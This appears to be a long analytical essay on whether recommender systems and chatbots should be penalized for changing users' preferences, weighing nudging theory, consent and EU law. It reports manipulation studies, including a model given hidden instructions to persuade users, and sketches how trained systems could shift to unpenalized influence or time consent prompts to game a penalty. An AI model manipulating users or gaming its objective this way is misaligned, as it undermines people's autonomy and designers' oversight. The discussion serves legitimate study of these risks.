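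The objection is therefore slightly wrong about what designers claim, since Carroll and colleagues never call their baselines authentic. But in practice, a system with equal weights bases two of its three scores on preferences the person does not currently have. Those preferences might also fail the philosophers' tests. Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, may have unhealthy patterns of thought that he never wanted and would not have accepted if he had noticed them forming.

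*Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) offers designers a more practical standard, drawn from psychology. It calls a preference agentic if it is stable, reasonable, autonomous and associated with well-being. People develop such preferences by trying to become who they want to be, noticing how it feels and adjusting. An aspiring astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves a course in astrochemistry may learn that a research job on the ground would suit them better. Many of the relevant feelings come after the choice, such as regret after eating a delicious burger, so a recommender that learns only from clicks would miss them. Fabian and Dold admit that their theory gives little insight into why people choose one brand of butter over another. It may be equally little help in deciding whether someone should listen to jazz, and much of what recommenders do involves choices of this kind.

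### The dispute over nudging

Economists and philosophers have been arguing about a similar problem since Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008. A nudge changes how a choice is arranged without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. The standard example is a pension plan that enrols employees automatically but lets them leave. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges as a way to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and so claim not to impose anyone else's values.

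Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, explains why that claim is hard to sustain. Mary, who is borderline diabetic, eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. She had no false beliefs about the mousse, nobody forced her to eat it, and at the time she preferred to. To call this a mistake by her own standards, an adviser must assume she has other preferences, truer than the ones she acted on.

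The economist Robert Sugden, with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, described this supposition as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, policymakers try to work out what the inner agent wants and help it get that. Hausman agrees with them that this view conflicts with a central finding of behavioural economics, that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice. A long-standing vegetarian is unlikely to order a steak, but her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might have been different if the restaurant had printed the menu in another font, so there may be no hidden ranking to recover.

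The ideal person behind the natural baseline, who can see everything available, closely resembles the inner rational agent. If people construct many of their preferences as they go, there may be no single answer to what this person would want. The random feed avoids this problem because simulating it produces definite numbers. But it loses the main reason for deferring to the ideal person, which is that this person knows all the options.

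Fabian and Dold describe a related danger in cafeterias. Some researchers propose smaller plates to correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food. But plate size also signals how much it is normal to eat, so a smaller plate may introduce a new bias when nobody has shown that people were biased before. A designer who treats a departure from the random feed as a distortion risks the same error.

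Hausman would still base nudges on general rules of prudence, such as that most people do well to save for retirement. A cafeteria manager who displays healthy food prominently cannot know whether it will benefit any particular customer, but it will do little harm and probably help many. Relying on such rules is more honest than claiming to know what each customer truly wants, and it could justify some limits on feeds. Nudges based on them can still backfire, as when the Chinese video platform promoted clips telling viewers to go to bed and late-night use went up. The rules also don't cover changes in taste between jazz and pop, or most other changes that a penalty would apply to.

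Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria manager who must put the food somewhere and may as well place the salad where people will choose it. On a single day, this affects only what customers eat. Kniess raises the deeper problem that if the arrangement becomes permanent and some people never see another kind of cafeteria, it will also affect what they like. Kniess calls this "preference architecture". Sunstein has acknowledged that the people who arrange choices may be "engineering the very judgment from which they are claiming authority".

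Kniess argues that this leaves Thaler and Sunstein with a dilemma. They hold that influence on choices is unavoidable, so it may as well improve people's lives. But influence on preferences is often unavoidable too. Either unavoidability also justifies shaping people's goals, which Thaler and Sunstein wanted to leave alone, or it does not justify steering people's choices.

Recommenders make the dilemma more pressing because they arrange choices for the same person hundreds of times a day. The penalty cannot fully avoid the dilemma by keeping these arrangements from shaping preferences, because holding someone's tastes near a baseline also shapes what they will want later. Kniess gives the example of a society whose customs lead most people to prefer an unhealthy diet. A government that nudged people who were wavering back towards that diet would be respecting existing preferences while helping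 to produce future ones.

Kniess's own solution begins with what John Rawls called primary goods, such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Institutions should shape malleable preferences in ways that increase people's share of these goods. They should follow robust preferences as long as those preferences are compatible with fair social arrangements and satisfying them does not undermine people's future share of primary goods. When primary goods conflict, citizens should settle priorities by democratic deliberation.

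For a recommender, this would support protecting Charlie's mental health even against his initial preferences, but it would give no reason to stop a listener from moving between genres. But Kniess writes about governments, and companies have no comparable procedure for settling priorities. Kniess also concedes that the solution looks circular, because citizens would be voting with preferences that earlier policies had shaped, and replies that free discussion can change those preferences too. This reply is weaker when much of the discussion takes place on the recommender's own feeds.

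### The argument that no design is neutral

Defenders of the penalty can reply that every arrangement of a feed influences users, just as every arrangement of a cafeteria influences customers. A designer who omits the penalty has also made a choice, as Carroll and colleagues argue, so it is not enough for critics to object that the penalty involves a designer's judgement.

Ordinary recommenders depend on such judgement too. Someone at Pinterest had to decide how much saving an item should count compared with hiding it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that the field of recommender systems lacks a coherent justification. Researchers commonly describe recommenders as estimating what users prefer and then recommending good items. That description justifies recommenders by their effect on welfare, measured by how well they satisfy preferences. Khosrowi and Beck object that the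 field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and that it loosely invokes economic theories that decades of research in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have contradicted.

If this criticism is right, there is no reason to treat an engagement-driven feed as the respectful default and a penalty as a departure from it. Serving Mary more mousse because she ate the first helping already assumes that her choice showed what was good for her. But the criticism also applies to the penalized objective, which adds up three sets of inferred preferences. If one set does not measure welfare, it is unclear why the sum of three would, unless their errors offset one another.

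The argument from neutrality is also too weak to support its defenders' conclusion. As Kniess observes about governments, if influence is unavoidable, it follows only that influencing people is not wrong in itself. It does not follow that they should be influenced in any particular direction, or that the aim should be their own good. The same premise would equally support a platform that pushed everyone towards exercise and one that pushed everyone towards its advertisers' products.

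Some recommenders influence users more than others. In the 2022 simulation, the unpenalized myopic recommender changed users' preferences much less than the unpenalized long-horizon one. A company that worries about changing people can therefore choose a design with less incentive to do so, without deciding what anyone's natural preferences would have been. The penalty does require that judgement, so it needs additional defence.

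Some critics of nudging say that intended influence needs more justification than side effects, because it imposes one person's will on another. This seems to favour leaving the penalty out when training shifts preferences unintentionally, but the distinction weakens once a company knows what its training does. An engineer who deploys a new recommender after seeing a forecast that it will draw users toward one set of tastes is responsible for the result, even if nobody wanted it.

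The rest of the objection concerns accountability. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi lists opacity among the ethical concerns about recommenders, because the underlying models are complex or even secret, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. A penalty could make this worse by adding a simulated random feed and two more weights that users cannot inspect. It could also improve accountability if the company published these details, because critics can dispute an explicit weight, whereas a recommender trained on engagement alone has no explicit weight on preference change.

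### OpenAI's published view of human agency

OpenAI addresses part of this question in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version on October 29, 2026 that is organized around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

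*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The Spec also rejects the opposite extreme, in which a model follows instructions only literally or tries to win immediate approval. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can point out that someone about to send an angry email may regret it. But it should not treat its forecast of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

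By that standard, the shift penalty looks doubtful. Its natural score is a forecast of what a person would value after a random feed, and the system acts on that forecast without telling anyone. A chatbot that followed the Spec would handle Charlie differently from one trained on his initial preferences. It could openly question his unhealthy patterns of thought and let him decide what to make of that.

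This approach still depends on the designer's judgement, because someone has to decide which considerations are relevant enough to raise, and even a purely informative prompt is selective. Sunstein admits the same about fuel-economy labels, which draw car buyers' attention to efficiency and away from speed or design. In the earlier *Our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI explains that it does not want to train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users give instructions. The Spec also describes what OpenAI wants, so it is not evidence that the models strengthen anyone's agency.

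The advice suits chatbots better than feeds. A chatbot can raise a concern when someone is about to act, and the person can answer. A recommender that serves hundreds of videos a day cannot discuss each one, so a designer following the same principle would have to ask users occasionally about their broad interests and use the answers to select many later videos.

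## Penalizing only certain ways of changing people

OpenAI's Model Spec would let a chatbot openly question Charlie's unhealthy patterns of thought, but not steer him out of them without telling him. Charlie might end up with the same preferences either way, so the Spec's distinction must depend on the method. A penalty could depend on the method too. On this view, changing someone's preferences is wrong only when the method is objectionable, so only then should it lower a system's score.

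Such a penalty might look like this:

Σₜ [ xₜ · uₜ − Σₖ wₖ mₖ(t) ]

Here xₜ · uₜ is still engagement, mₖ(t) is how much the system uses mechanism k at step t, and wₖ is the weight the designer gives that mechanism. Deception would have a large weight, and accurate information would have a weight of zero. The formula has no baseline, so a system isn't penalized when a listener comes to love jazz unless it used a penalized mechanism.

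Penalizing only certain ways of changing people answers much of the charge of status quo bias. A system is penalized equally for deceiving someone into or out of liking jazz, so present tastes get no special protection. The formula can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, even though their ratings were identical. A system would probably need false claims to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but the AI trainer could get Diana to exercise by reminding her that she usually feels better afterward.

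### Which mechanisms people accept

The reply works only if designers can tell acceptable mechanisms from unacceptable ones. Some are easy to place.

| Mechanism | Example | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A warning that a channel's recipes are unsafe | Accepted |
| Argument | A case for changing careers | Accepted |
| Exposure | Jazz in a pop listener's feed | Disputed |
| Repetition | Five sport clips every evening | Disputed |
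| Habit formation | Videos that start by themselves | Disputed |
| Removal of alternatives | A feed that stops showing history | Disputed |
| Exploited weakness | Casino clips for someone trying to quit gambling | Rejected |
| Deception | A fake review | Rejected |

Information and argument give people something they can examine and reject. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call this rational persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They contrast it with manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. The two often occur together, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Diana's AI trainer could easily do both.

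People can manipulate others with true information. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, imagine someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Conversely, a graphic picture of a smoker's lungs may give the smoker no new information, yet it isn't clearly manipulative.

The disputed mechanisms are harder to judge because people value them in some settings and resent them in others. People learn the piano through repetition, and advertisers use it to sell soft drinks. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that moral education should shape desire through habit to Aristotle, and schools still try to make fairness and self-control habitual. Every ranking has to leave something out, but Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a recommender could be exercising coercive power if it hides results for its own ends from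 people who rely on it. These hard cases are a problem for this reply because a feed changes tastes mainly by choosing what to show, how often, and what to leave out.

### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

In a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect which changes happen. Ammann concludes that developers should make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. On this account, a chatbot that keeps Charlie from questioning his own thinking commits a wrong comparable to manipulating him.

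Ammann's preliminary test of legitimacy is self-determination, roughly how far the person directs the change. The test works well in clear cases, such as distinguishing someone who changes their mind after reading and reflecting from someone a system has tricked. But Ammann accepts that self-determination doesn't settle everything. For example, someone might freely sign an agreement that restricts their future self, knowing that this later self may object.

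Ordinary changes of taste are another difficulty. Alice never decided to become a sports fan, but hardly anyone decides to like the music their friends play. A strict standard that allowed only the changes people decide on would make most changes of taste illegitimate, even those that don't involve software. Nearly everything a feed does would be allowed if it were enough that Alice could have stopped watching.

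### Four marks of manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues look for more measurable criteria. They describe four features used to define manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking for a path from the system's actions, through the person's preferences, to its reward. Such a path exists for a long-horizon recommender. But training may never find the strategy that would increase the reward, so a system with the incentive may not act on it. A chatbot can also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and internet posts, even if it was never rewarded for influencing its users.

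A system has intent in this sense if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which requires no claim about a machine's mind. One possible test is to change how the system's actions influence people and see whether it adapts. Suppose sport clips stopped changing Alice's tastes and travel clips started to. If the recommender then switched to travel, even if this immediately reduced engagement, that would be evidence of intent. Researchers have not agreed on how much evidence is enough.

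Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because people can't consent to or resist influence they don't notice. Asking people whether they noticed it is unreliable, since the question may suggest the answer. Because few users understand how a feed works, almost everything a recommender does is somewhat covert. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. For instance, a companion app can manipulate a user by begging them not to log off, while hiding very little about its aim.

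The harm criterion is the biggest problem for this reply. On one definition, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, so someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss two possible baselines for that estimate, the person's initial state and their natural shifts, which are the same two that the 2022 penalty uses. They admit that choosing between them involves value judgements. A designer who includes harm in the definition of what to penalize therefore still has to choose a baseline, which a penalty on mechanisms was supposed to avoid.

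A definition of manipulation that doesn't require harm can include helpful influence. Some researchers count all intentional influence as manipulation, which would include software that orders maths exercises to improve students' understanding. Carroll, Chan and colleagues do not settle on a definition but still think precautions are justified.

### Google DeepMind's tests of chatbots

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, avoid part of this difficulty by separating harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even if it fails or happens to benefit them. Rational persuasion doesn't harm autonomy, but it can still have a harmful outcome, as when good advice about diet leads someone to develop an eating disorder. Outcomes depend on the user, since counting calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight.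 But a developer can object to gaslighting without knowing anything about the user.

El-Sayed and colleagues rank six groups of mechanisms by the risk of harm in the process of influencing someone. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as threats and scapegoating, rank highest. Human-like presentation, building trust, and altering how choices are arranged fall in the middle, and personalization ranks lowest. They developed the ranking for chatbots, and it is less useful for recommenders, which work largely by personalizing what people see and arranging their choices. A penalty weighted in this order would apply only lightly to most of what a feed does.

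Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, turned this approach into an experiment with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read cards that argued for one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to push them towards one side. One version of the instruction also told the model to use manipulative tactics, and the other told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

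In the conversations about public policy, another language model searched for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of responses when the instruction called for manipulation and in 8.8 percent when it did not. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance and health, the manipulative version had a clearer advantage on some measures.

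Some tactics may even have backfired. People moved less towards the model's position when it appealed to fear and guilt, and more when it tried to turn them against an outside group. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

El-Sayed and colleagues argued for targeting the process partly on the grounds that manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely. The policy results offer little support for this claim, although Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and behaviour, not whether people ended up worse off. Penalizing these tactics might make a system more honest without reducing how much it changes people. That is acceptable if the process itself is wrong, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped to limit drift.

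The experiment is also a poor test of covertness, because both versions of the model had a hidden goal. Both could therefore count as manipulative by that criterion, even the one instructed not to deceive.

### A rule about factual errors

Kanwal and Tran propose a narrower rule, which they call epistemic integrity. A system must not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences:

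expected error(bₜ₊₁) ≤ error(bₜ)

for every such belief b, at every step t. If a belief is a forecast, designers can measure its error with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true.

Suppose the food-preserving recipes on Alice's favourite channel are unsafe, but she thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that they are. Her error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. A warning that raises her estimate to 80 percent reduces the error to 0.04, so the factual-error rule allows it, although the 2022 penalty might have counted it against the recommender. If the recommender instead shows her only glowing reviews and her estimate falls to 5 percent, the error rises to 0.90, which breaks the rule.

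The rule also covers some manipulation by true statements. Telling a traveller true stories about plane crashes would break it if the stories left the traveller with a more exaggerated idea of the danger. Because the rule concerns beliefs, designers don't have to decide which tastes are good.

To apply the rule, someone still has to decide what is true, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. The rule as written may also be too strict, because it forbids making any relevant belief less accurate at any step. A tutor who starts with a simplified account of a subject could break it by temporarily making one belief less accurate.

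The rule's larger limitation is that many preferences don't depend on a factual mistake. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement, so the rule would not stop a chatbot from encouraging Charlie to believe that he deserves to be unhappy. It also would not stop Alice's month of sport, during which she might not form any false beliefs.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already prohibits certain ways of influencing people. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

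The ban is narrower than it sounds. A system breaks the Act's rule on techniques only if it distorts behaviour by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A fake review that gets someone to try jazz would not break the rule, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals might still add up to a large harm to society. The rule depends on outcomes and on what people would otherwise have done, as well as on the mechanism of influence.

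The word "purposefully" is also a problem, because a trained system may do things nobody intended. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman suggest using incentive and intent to distinguish systematic manipulation from accidents. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) accepts that both are hard to prove in an AI system, but says courts could look instead at the designer's intentions or at whether the effect was foreseeable. Foreseeability would suit recommenders well, since a company can forecast a feed's effects before deploying it.

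*Manipulation and the AI Act* notes that harm can accumulate, and gives the example of years lost to mindless scrolling. Article 5 would be hard to apply to such a case, because the user makes thousands of trivial decisions, none of which does significant harm on its own.

### Classifying real conversations

Penalizing mechanisms also requires recognizing them in real use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried something close to this with 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from one week of Anthropic's Claude.ai traffic in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe.

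Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common of the three, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. In the typical case of value distortion, users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and Claude gave confident verdicts.

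Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but no distorted value judgements. They found none largely because of their definition, which exempts "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective and comes to feel that a new view is their own. To count as distorted, a user had to adopt a value from the AI and then express regret or discomfort about it in the same conversation.

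The exemption is sensible, because without it the classifier would flag every good argument that changed someone's mind. But it also exempts any manipulation that leaves the person content. In practice, most users whose beliefs Claude had helped to distort kept those beliefs and showed no sign of regret. If values work the same way, this method would miss most of the cases that worry people.

The validation was modest. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the model matched 74 percent of those 350 ratings exactly and came within one level of 96 percent. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because the scales have only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Sharma and colleagues could not test their classifier on distorted value judgements that had actually happened, because they could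 not find an example. They describe their results as a broad picture, not precise estimates.

The study does give a reason to want some penalty. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which developers use to score answers in training, on 360 prompts designed to invite responses that encourage users to hand over their judgement. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of such responses. Ordinary training may therefore do little to discourage them.

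### Change without a forbidden mechanism

The hardest case for this reply is influence that involves no deception, pressure or false belief. Exposure can change what someone likes even when every item is honest and the person chose to watch it, as in Alice's month of sport. If designers give exposure a weight of zero, the penalty doesn't cover the example that motivated it. If they give it a positive weight, the system is penalized for introducing anyone to jazz, and the objection about discovery applies again.

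Chatbots can have a similar effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked with a chatbot that acted as a thinking partner. It named no values and argued for no position, so a penalty on manipulative tactics would not have applied to it. Yet people's value priorities shifted about as much as in experiments that deliberately set out to change them. The effect had receded by the next task, so a single conversation of this kind poses little threat.

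How long a change lasts doesn't show whether the method that caused it was acceptable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots steered people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the shift persisted for 14 days. A change caused by a good argument ought to last at least that long too.

Mechanisms are also hard to identify from the data, because Alice's clicks would look much the same whether she had learned something about sport, grown used to it or found nothing else to watch. Chat transcripts reveal more, because a threat or a false claim appears in the text, but a system's hidden goal may not. Even with transcripts, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, because they had validated their automated judge only there.

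If a system can gain by changing someone, penalizing one way of doing it may make another more attractive. Suppose changing Alice's tastes is worth 10 points of later engagement. The system could change them with false claims without losing any points, or through repeated exposure, which would lose 3 points along the way. Without a penalty, the system does better by lying, gaining 10 points rather than 7. A 5-point penalty on deception reduces the gain from lying to 5, so repeated exposure becomes the better strategy. The penalty stops the system from lying to Alice, but her tastes change just as much.

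No experiment here trained a system under such a penalty and observed it switching to methods that weren't penalized. But the policy results from Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such methods are available, because the model with far fewer manipulative responses was about as persuasive. Farquhar and others proposed path-specific objectives, which are meant to remove the incentive instead by training a system to ignore any reward it could gain by changing a "delicate" part of the user's state, such as mood or beliefs.

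### Who writes the list

Designers still have to choose the mechanisms and their weights. El-Sayed and colleagues drew up their list from a literature review and workshops with academics, and kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly linked to persuasion. They call the list a starting point and say their ranking "is not an exact science". If a system discovered a new way to influence people, the list would not include it.

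Drawing fine distinctions also requires judgement. Under the rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote, Claude distorts a user's values if it makes its own confident moral judgement of the user's partner, but not if it only agrees with the user's moral judgement. That line is reasonable, but someone could argue that agreeing with an angry user does as much damage.

Judging methods is still less intrusive than judging tastes. People who disagree about religion or music can usually agree that a company shouldn't lie to change anyone's mind about them, so a penalty on deception gives designers little power to impose their own preferences. Designers have much more of that power when they decide which uses of repetition and habit to penalize, because there is no such agreement about these, and much of a feed's influence comes from them. Whether it is objectionable to show Alice five sport clips an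 evening may depend more on whether she asked for them than on how they change her preferences.

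## Letting people opt in to change

Another reply to the critics is to exempt from the penalty any change that the user has asked for, such as learning to enjoy classical music or losing a taste for outrage, and keep the penalty for all other changes. If Alice had asked for five sport clips every evening so that she could enjoy football with a new flatmate, few people would object that the feed had changed her.

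Letting users opt in to change directly addresses the charge of paternalism, because on Dworkin's definition paternalism requires acting without the person's consent. It also lets users choose the direction of change. For example, Charlie could ask his therapy chatbot to help him question his unhealthy patterns of thought, and the chatbot would not be penalized for helping.

### A penalty with an exemption

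In one possible design, the user names a direction, a limit and a period. Engineers could then train the system on

Σₜ [ xₜ · uₜ − λ ‖sₜ‖ ]

where xₜ · uₜ is engagement as before, λ is the strength of the penalty, and sₜ is the part of the shift that the user did not request. To find sₜ, subtract the user's tastes on the day of the request from their tastes now, then leave out any requested change up to the limit. The straight-line length of what remains is ‖sₜ‖.

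Suppose a listener values pop at 1.0 and classical music at 0.1, and asks the system to raise classical to 0.7 within three months. If the system does this and leaves other tastes alone, it incurs no penalty. If it also gives the listener a taste of 0.3 for celebrity gossip, the penalty applies to that 0.3.

Tastes may not change one at a time, though. Under the one-percent rule used earlier for Alice, 110 classical pieces in a row would raise classical to 0.7, but pop would fall to 0.33. The unrequested loss of 0.67 is larger than the requested gain of 0.6. Mixing in pop would slow the loss, but a feed of half pop and half classical would never take classical above 0.5. If people change this way, the system can't grant the request without incurring a penalty. The designer would have to forecast the loss of pop and ask whether the listener accepts it.

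At the end of the period, the user reviews what the feed played and how their tastes seem to have changed, then decides whether to keep or reverse the change. Cancelling the request takes one click, but in this example the listener would need about 190 pop songs to bring pop back up to 0.9 and classical down to 0.1. A review after the first 20 pieces would be more useful, because pop would have fallen only to 0.82.

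The designer still needs a baseline for every taste the listener did not mention. The formula uses the listener's tastes on the day of the request, so someone who asks only about classical music stays tied to their existing tastes in everything else, including genres they have never heard of and so could not have asked for.

### Wanting different preferences

In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George gives a reason to care about such requests. He argues that people's preferences about their preferences matter to their welfare, and that markets are bad at giving people the preferences they want to have. Suppose two people watch outrage clips every night and enjoy them equally, but one wishes the appetite would go away. Their engagement scores would be the same. On George's view, the one with that wish is worse off, and a company that cultivated the appetite has done harm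 even though it keeps satisfying that appetite.

George's measure, like Frankfurt's account of authenticity, relies on higher-order desires. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that these desires often change along with ordinary ones, and he asks why they should have priority. Someone who wishes they liked opera might do better to drop the wish, especially if it comes from worrying about what their colleagues think.

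People who ask to change often can't say exactly what they are asking for. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to value classical music. The student can't yet appreciate the music well enough for its value to be the whole reason for going. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic" because it anticipates a value the student does not yet fully grasp. On this account the student can still be acting rationally, which supports letting people opt in. But an aspiring listener can't specify the aim as precisely as a target of 0.7 implies, so the design should let them revise it as they learn more about the music.

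Callard's aspirants also do much of the work of changing themselves. A feed that slips symphonies between pop songs might produce the same taste in someone who barely pays attention. The listener may be glad of the new taste, but has made much less effort to understand the music than Callard's student.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Big Decisions* (2006) distinguishes opting, in which a person knowingly makes a life-changing decision, from drifting, in which a person changes just as much step by step without facing the decision. Feeds mostly change people by drift, and a request would turn some of that drift into a decision. Few changes in musical taste are big decisions, so the distinction matters more for someone whose feed is gradually drawing them into a political movement or away from a religion.

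In *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, Reijula and Hertwig (2020) propose a more everyday model, in which people are taught how nudges work so that they can use them on themselves. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it hardens, so that they have time to reconsider while it softens. Someone who checks social media too often can make a news site their browser's home page. Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging avoids the usual worries about autonomy because people set up these nudges for themselves and decide how hard they will be to undo.

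An opt-in feed only partly fits this model. The person who puts the chocolate spread in the fridge understands what they have done and can take it out again, whereas the listener asks a company to make hundreds of small choices that the listener will never inspect. The company may also have designed the system that makes those choices to serve other goals, such as profit.

Reijula and Hertwig also warn that a person can have too much self-control, and that a micromanaged life loses spontaneity. Someone who asked their feed to remove every frivolous taste might get what they asked for and enjoy life less. Reijula and Hertwig still think failures of self-control cause much more suffering than excessive discipline does. They present their examples as illustrations and say nobody has tested them as policies.

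### Consenting to the unknown

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a deeper problem, which is that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Pettigrew's example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. They now prefer their life with close friends and voluntary work, but they know they would come to value being a parent more if they adopted. They can't fully know what parenthood would be like for them, and the values they would use to judge it depend on what they choose.

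This argument is weak against a request for help enjoying classical music. The listener can hear a symphony tonight, and if they end up with a taste they don't want, they have lost little. The argument is much stronger when someone asks a chatbot to help them become religious or care less about their career. They can learn about people who have made the change, but they can't try out the conviction before deciding whether they want it.

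Consent still has some value when it rests on imperfect knowledge. Pettigrew describes a person who values self-direction and joins the police knowing that officers nearly always become more conformist. That person can't know what it will be like to value conformity, but we wouldn't usually say that someone else should have decided for them. They have consented to a risk, which is a good reason to let them go ahead but a weak reason to hold them to the choice once they know more.

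### Binding a later self

A request has no effect unless it restrains the person who made it at least a little. Suppose a user asks on Monday to see fewer posts that provoke outrage, then clicks on them on election night. If the system follows every click, Monday's request is useless, but if it ignores the clicks, it lets the user's earlier preference overrule the later one.

Reijula and Hertwig recall how Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In Pettigrew's modern version, someone wants five minutes on social media but knows that, once logged in, they will want thirty, so they can install an app that logs them off after five. Many philosophers think that removing an option someone would have chosen reduces that person's autonomy. Pettigrew notes that whether the app does this may depend on whether autonomy belongs to the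 whole person, who planned to log off, or to the self at each moment, including the later self who wants to stay logged in.

In cases of temptation, the original preference soon returns. As a practical compromise, the system could wait a day before it acts on a user's decision to cancel an earlier request. A user who wanted outrage only on election night will probably have lost the urge by then, and one who has really changed their mind has to wait only a day.

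A delay of a year would be much harder to defend. Pettigrew objects to a theory of rational planning that tells people to follow their earlier plan exactly, because it leaves no room for forming new preferences and acting on them. A standing request has the same fault if it never expires. Reijula and Hertwig note that people in many countries cannot make legally binding agreements with their future selves, and there is no better case for letting a feed enforce one.

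### Requests that a system has shaped

After her month of sport clips, Alice might well opt in to more sport, but the system would have produced that request as well as her taste for sport. Asking her when she first joined would avoid this, but she would then know little about what the platform offers. A company could ask both times, but it would need a way to decide between conflicting answers.

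Pettigrew gives an extreme case from work by Paul and Sunstein. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. The parent comes to love the child, learns about the methods, and is happy that the government used them. By Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, the government did nothing wrong. Most people would disagree, so an opt-in rule should not accept later approval in place of a prior request.

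Even a request made beforehand can be influenced, and exempting requested changes from the penalty rewards a long-horizon system for prompting such requests. Suppose changing Alice's taste for sport would bring 10 points of later engagement, but an unrequested change would incur a penalty of 12, so the system gains nothing by making it. If the system can instead show her a button offering more sport, and three people in ten press it, each showing is worth 3 points on average. Training would then favour showing the button when people are more likely to press it, such as just after an exciting match. To prevent this, the company would have to stop the part of the system that it trains on engagement from controlling the timing and wording of such offers.

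People can also seem to make requests without meaning to. The University of St.Gallen notes that people in the experiment on X kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. If a company treated each follow as a request for similar posts, it would count the algorithm's influence as the user's consent. A button that reset the feed but kept the user following those accounts would also undo much less than users expected.

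### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to always offer a recommender option that is not based on profiling, as the legal study *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains. This option lets users opt out of personalization, but it does not let them say how they want to change. Its history still shows how a choice required by law can come to exist in name only.

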